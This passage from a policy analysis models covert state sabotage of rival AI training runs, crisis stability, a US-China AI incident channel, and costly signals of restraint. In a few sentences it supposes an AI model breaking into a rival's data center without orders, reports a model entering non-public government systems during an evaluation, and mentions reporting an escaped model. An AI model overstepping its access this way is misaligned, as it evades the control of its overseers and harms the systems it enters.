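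If AGI requires enormous computing facilities, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Mueller adds that most measures for protecting an AI program give their owner little offensive power, so they needn't frighten a rival much. Frelinger and Mueller make resilience part of a strategy to keep the United States from strategic disaster during the race, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

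A will probably be protected against sabotage before it is protected against strikes. An advanced AI model can help engineers find and fix software weaknesses within months, while new data centers take much longer to build. Mueller notes that private companies may also resist giving up efficiency for resilience. A could therefore spend several years protected against sabotage but not against strikes, the most dangerous combination in the table. B might also strike early if it saw A moving its chips to safer sites.

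B would lose far more than 60 by striking if A might answer with nuclear weapons. If the loss were 300, strong defenses against sabotage alone would lower the level of fear at which B strikes from about 967 to 414. The defenses would still make a strike more likely, but only if B feared something close to destruction. The last row of the table is closest to what MAIM's supporters want, because A stays open to sabotage and B never needs to bomb anything. But A has to put up with a great deal of sabotage, which few governments would agree to.

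### When it makes a crisis safer

Covert sabotage helps crisis stability only if B would otherwise do something worse. In the chain at the start of this section, A either blames the wrong party or sees a wider attack 27 percent of the time. If 5 percent of those cases lead to war, each act of sabotage carries a war risk of about 1.4 percent. Even if sabotage removes all temptation to strike, it makes war less likely only if the chance that B would otherwise have started one is above 1.4 percent. If detection and tracing improve as described earlier but A understands B's intentions no better, that threshold rises to about 2.2 percent.

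A desperate B would easily pass this test, but a merely worried B might not. If Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely anyway, most sabotage would add more risk than it removed.

Much also depends on what else B might have broken into. Rendall and colleagues point out that after a secret cyberattack, a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Each side might then expect to win. If A instead finds B's malware in a data center, it might wonder whether there is more in its military networks and want to use its forces before B can disable them. Sabotage is much safer in a crisis if A can quickly establish that the damage stopped at the training run, and if A's military systems don't depend on the same networks as the data center.

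### When it slows the race

A's reaction to sabotage matters more for arms race stability than the damage does. Suppose A is 20 months from its goal and sabotage delays it by two months. If A then works 10 percent faster, it finishes on the original date. If it gained that speed by skipping safety tests, B's rival finishes just as soon, but with a less trustworthy system. Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60 percent after the 2021 sabotage shows that a government can respond to sabotage by speeding up.

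Sabotage also changes the gap between rivals, which affects how carefully both work. Emery and colleagues modeled a race in which each side can improve its chances of winning by spending less on safety. They found that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety spending when they learn they are close. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level.

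Sabotage that erases a rival's lead may make both sides less careful, even if it causes exactly the delay the saboteur wanted. Suppose A has a 95 percent chance of winning with a three-month lead over B and a 50 percent chance with no lead. Either side can save two weeks by skipping some safety tests. With the three-month lead, skipping them raises A's chance of winning by only about 2 points, to 97 percent. If B's sabotage has wiped out the lead, skipping them raises A's chance from 50 to 62 percent. B also has more reason to skip tests, because doing so would have raised its own chance by about 3 points before the sabotage and raises it by 12 afterward.

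The secrecy that follows sabotage can make the race safer or more dangerous. In the model, if the slightly stronger side is almost certain to win, rivals can be safer when they don't know each other's abilities, because they can't tell that they are closely matched. If luck plays a larger part, openness is often safer. Emery and colleagues think luck matters a good deal in real technology races, so they expect that hiding the project would usually increase the danger. Their example is the Manhattan Project, which went ahead despite physicists' safety concerns partly because the US government didn't know how far Germany had gotten. The project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

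Sabotage is therefore most likely to slow the race safely when A has a long lead and loses only part of it. If A is nine months ahead, the largest recent estimate of the American lead over China, losing three months still leaves it well in front, with little to gain from skipping tests. If the real gap is only a few weeks, the same sabotage would put B in the lead, and A would have to choose between catching up and sabotaging B in return.

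## Direct channels and open signals

State A's cabinet could ask B what happened before choosing a response. B's foreign ministry has already told reporters it knows nothing. On a private line between the two governments, B could repeat that denial, hint at the truth, or, if the incident was an accident, explain that before A retaliates.

A private line helps A read B's intention, the step that AI tools help with least. Of every 1,000 acts of sabotage in the earlier example, A understood 147 as limited warnings and mistook another 147 for the start of a wider attack. If asking B what it wanted raised A's chance of a correct reading from 50 to 80 percent, A would understand 235 and mistake 59. The line wouldn't help in the 580 cases where A sees no attack.

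By asking, A also reveals to B that it noticed the damage, and perhaps which clue exposed it. If the collapse was an accident, A has told its main rival that it lost seven weeks of work. Once A has asked, it can't pretend that it never suspected anything, so if it then does nothing, B learns that A will put up with sabotage.

### Can A believe a denial?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call private diplomatic assurances "cheap talk", because a state loses nothing by making them, whether or not it means them. They are writing about promises of future behavior, but a denial has the same weakness. B would deny wrecking the run if it were innocent, but also if it were guilty and only wanted the delay.

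Suppose A is 60 percent sure that B caused the odd fault just after the deadline in the earlier case. Suppose also that an innocent B always denies it, while a guilty B denies it 90 percent of the time and otherwise drops a hint. After a denial, A should still be about 57 percent sure. In practice, even a hint may be a lie, since B could take credit for an accident to look tougher than it is, without the expense or risk of an operation.

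B can do better by offering something A can check, such as records of what its hackers were doing that week. Suppose an innocent B would make such an offer half the time and a guilty B only 5 percent of the time. If B makes the offer, A's estimate of the chance that B is guilty drops from 60 to 13 percent. If B doesn't, the estimate rises to 74 percent, even if B is innocent and kept quiet to protect its secrets.

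Repeated use might also keep B honest on the line. If A eventually discovers half of B's lies, and being believed in future is worth 10 to B, then B should lie only when it gains more than 5. That could make B truthful about minor incidents, but it won't do so for a run that B thinks will lead to superintelligence, which is when A most needs the truth.

The timing of a message can do more than its wording to make it believable. Suppose one of B's AI models breaks into A's data center during a test, without orders. If B reports this before A notices, B can no longer pass the damage off as a fault. A saboteur who wanted to delay A secretly wouldn't do that, so the early report is evidence against secret sabotage. The same explanation given two days after A complains is just an excuse. But even with an early report, the break-in could have been a deliberate warning, since B would then want A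 to know about it.

Incidents like this already happen. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect Washington.

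### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began setting up a line for AI incidents in the fall of 2026. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed notifications about AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how they would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

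President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week, and each government published its own summary. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American summary uses nearly the same words but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the American summary and notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify.

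Bessent gave more detail in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

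| Arrangement | What it covers | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' summaries |
| Incident channel | "AI incidents", without a definition | Both governments' summaries |
| Alerts | Serious incidents involving a country's own models | Bessent's speech |
| Exchange of testing methods | Checks on advanced models before release | Bessent's speech, as an expectation |
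| Military crisis communication | Crisis communication and prevention | China's summary, as a memorandum the militaries will conclude "as soon as possible" |
| Human role in military decisions | Decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |

Bessent gave no start date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Public statements also leave out who would staff it and what either side should do after an alert.

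Neither the Chinese summary nor the passages that Berkowitz quotes from the American one mention sabotage. The suspicious collapse of a training run might count as an "AI incident", since nobody has defined the term. But Bessent describes a line on which each government reports trouble with its own models. B could use it to report a model that escaped, and A could report its own failed run. The public wording doesn't entitle A to ask whether B was responsible or oblige B to answer. It also doesn't provide for rivals to explain an escalation ladder to each other, as MAIM's supporters want. The planned military memorandum might cover an accusation of sabotage, but its terms aren't public, and the victim here is a company.

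The channel could still prevent a false alarm. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed incident categories and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, even without strategic trust. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

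A direct channel also helps only if someone answers. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok add that the plan so far has no role for private companies. In A, the company's engineers would be the first to know about the collapse, and they have the logs.

### Promising not to dominate

A private line can clear up what B did, but B acted out of fear of what A will do with superintelligence, and the line doesn't remove that fear. Patell and Guest propose that the United States address it openly through restraint, meaning a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made it easy. They aim to make preventive war less likely, but they don't claim that restraint is the best way to do so.

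They list measures the United States could start now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and make those documents hard to change. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint. It could also end, at least for weapons derived from AI, the special secrecy status that lets the Defense Department limit what most members of Congress learn about certain weapons programs.

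Congress could also tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. A president must normally tell the intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but exceptions in the law could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. If Congress closed these exceptions, a president who wanted to sabotage a Chinese training run would have to tell more people first, and any of them might object or leak the plan.

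Other measures are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. Patell and Guest call this second idea a foreclosure guarantee, an action that removes the option of domination instead of making it less attractive.

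Most of these measures are costly signals because the United States would lose its reputation, political support or property if it broke the promise. Patell and Guest use a version of Fearon's model to show that the timing of this loss matters a great deal. Suppose an aggressive A would gain 100 by dominating B, a restrained A would gain nothing, and either type would lose 40 in a preventive war.

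If A has to accept a loss up front to show restraint, the signal fails. A restrained A would accept a loss of up to 40 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would accept up to 140, because it avoids the war and also collects the 100 later. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive A would therefore deter the restrained one too. This is the reverse of an ordinary threat, where a state that means its threat will accept a larger loss than one that doesn't.

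A penalty that applies only if A breaks its promise can work. If the penalty is more than 100, even an aggressive A leaves B alone, so it no longer matters that B can't tell which kind of A it faces.

Patell and Guest doubt that real penalties could be that large. Under what they call the power shift problem, assets that seem valuable today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI, and a country that dominated the world would have little reason to worry about its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, either. There is also a type shift problem, since new leaders can take office and old ones can change their minds once they have the power.

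Verification is just as hard. B would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't help dominate it, and that A has no secret ones. Some of the measures could alarm B, because B might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that A expects to have them soon.

Restraint looks more practical if B is unsure about the danger. Suppose B sees a 50 percent chance that AI could give any country such dominance, a 50 percent chance that A would be the one to get it, and a 60 percent chance that A would abuse it. Multiplied together, these give a 15 percent chance of disaster. If B would go to war at 10 percent or more, A only needs to lower B's estimate of the chance of abuse from 60 percent to below 40 percent.

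But a promise that prevents a war may not prevent sabotage, because sabotage would hurt B less than a war would. In the earlier example with weak defenses, B struck openly if it expected to lose more than 167 from A's success, and sabotaged A if it expected to lose between 20 and 167. If restraint cut B's expected loss from 200 to 100, B would switch from an open strike to sabotage. A would have to cut B's expected loss below 20 to stop B from sabotaging its training runs.

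### Open signals against deniable ones

| Signal | Credibility | Clarity | Reversibility | Escalation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open restraint | Weak if only a promise; stronger if breaking it is expensive | High, though hard to verify | Easy, unless outsiders control the penalty | Low |
| Open threat | High if the leader would suffer for backing down | High | Hard | High if the rival refuses |
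| Deniable act without a message | Depends on the risk of exposure | Low | B can stop quietly, but can't undo the damage | Low if A sees an accident; high if A sees a campaign |
| Deniable act after a private demand | Same, with a clearer link to B's demand | High for A, low for outsiders | B can drop the demand quietly | Moderate; an accident may look like the threatened attack |

Signals, whether threats or promises of restraint, are usually hard to believe if they are easy to take back. A deniable act partly avoids this problem, because the damage is real even if B later drops its demand. But A still has to learn what B wants, so B communicates mostly through its private demand.

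B should therefore try the demand alone first. If A complies, B avoids the risks of sabotage. If A doesn't believe the demand, sabotage may make it somewhat more credible, but it also makes A less likely to believe B's later promises of restraint.

### Investigating together

If neither side trusts the other's account, they could let someone examine the evidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. A joint investigation of a collapsed run would require A to disclose much more. B's experts would see how A builds its systems and, if B was guilty, would learn which traces exposed it. Independent experts would be safer, but many of the people who understand such systems work for the companies in the race.

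Leaving the job to the company involved avoids these problems, but others then have to take its word. After the Australian incident, OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had accessed records tied to individual patients. A rival government would probably want more than the company's own statement.

Good investigators would prevent some wrongful retaliation. In the example where A is 60 percent sure of sabotage, 150 of every 249 faults are sabotage and 99 are accidents. If investigators find the cause of 80 percent of the accidents, they clear B in 79 cases. That leaves 150 cases of sabotage and about 20 unexplained accidents, so A is 88 percent sure of sabotage in the remaining cases.

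That extra certainty makes it harder for A to stand down. Clinton didn't retaliate for the attack on the USS Cole because he lacked firm proof of who was responsible, and a joint report could leave A's leaders without that reason for holding back. If the findings are public, A's cabinet also can't blame a hardware failure.

To protect the cabinet, investigators would have to preserve the ambiguity by publishing nothing about any incident and reporting only to the two governments. Both leaders could then blame the hardware in public, as long as nobody leaked the report. If investigators published only the accidents, outsiders would read a missing explanation as a sign of sabotage, and those who had been 60 percent sure of it would become 88 percent sure too.

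The two governments would also have to agree to investigations before anything went wrong. If B had already sabotaged A, it would have good reason to refuse, and A would treat the refusal as evidence of guilt. If investigations were automatic, B would know in advance that A was likely to learn the truth. That would discourage sabotage meant only as a secret delay, but if B wanted to send a warning, it could count on the investigators to deliver it.
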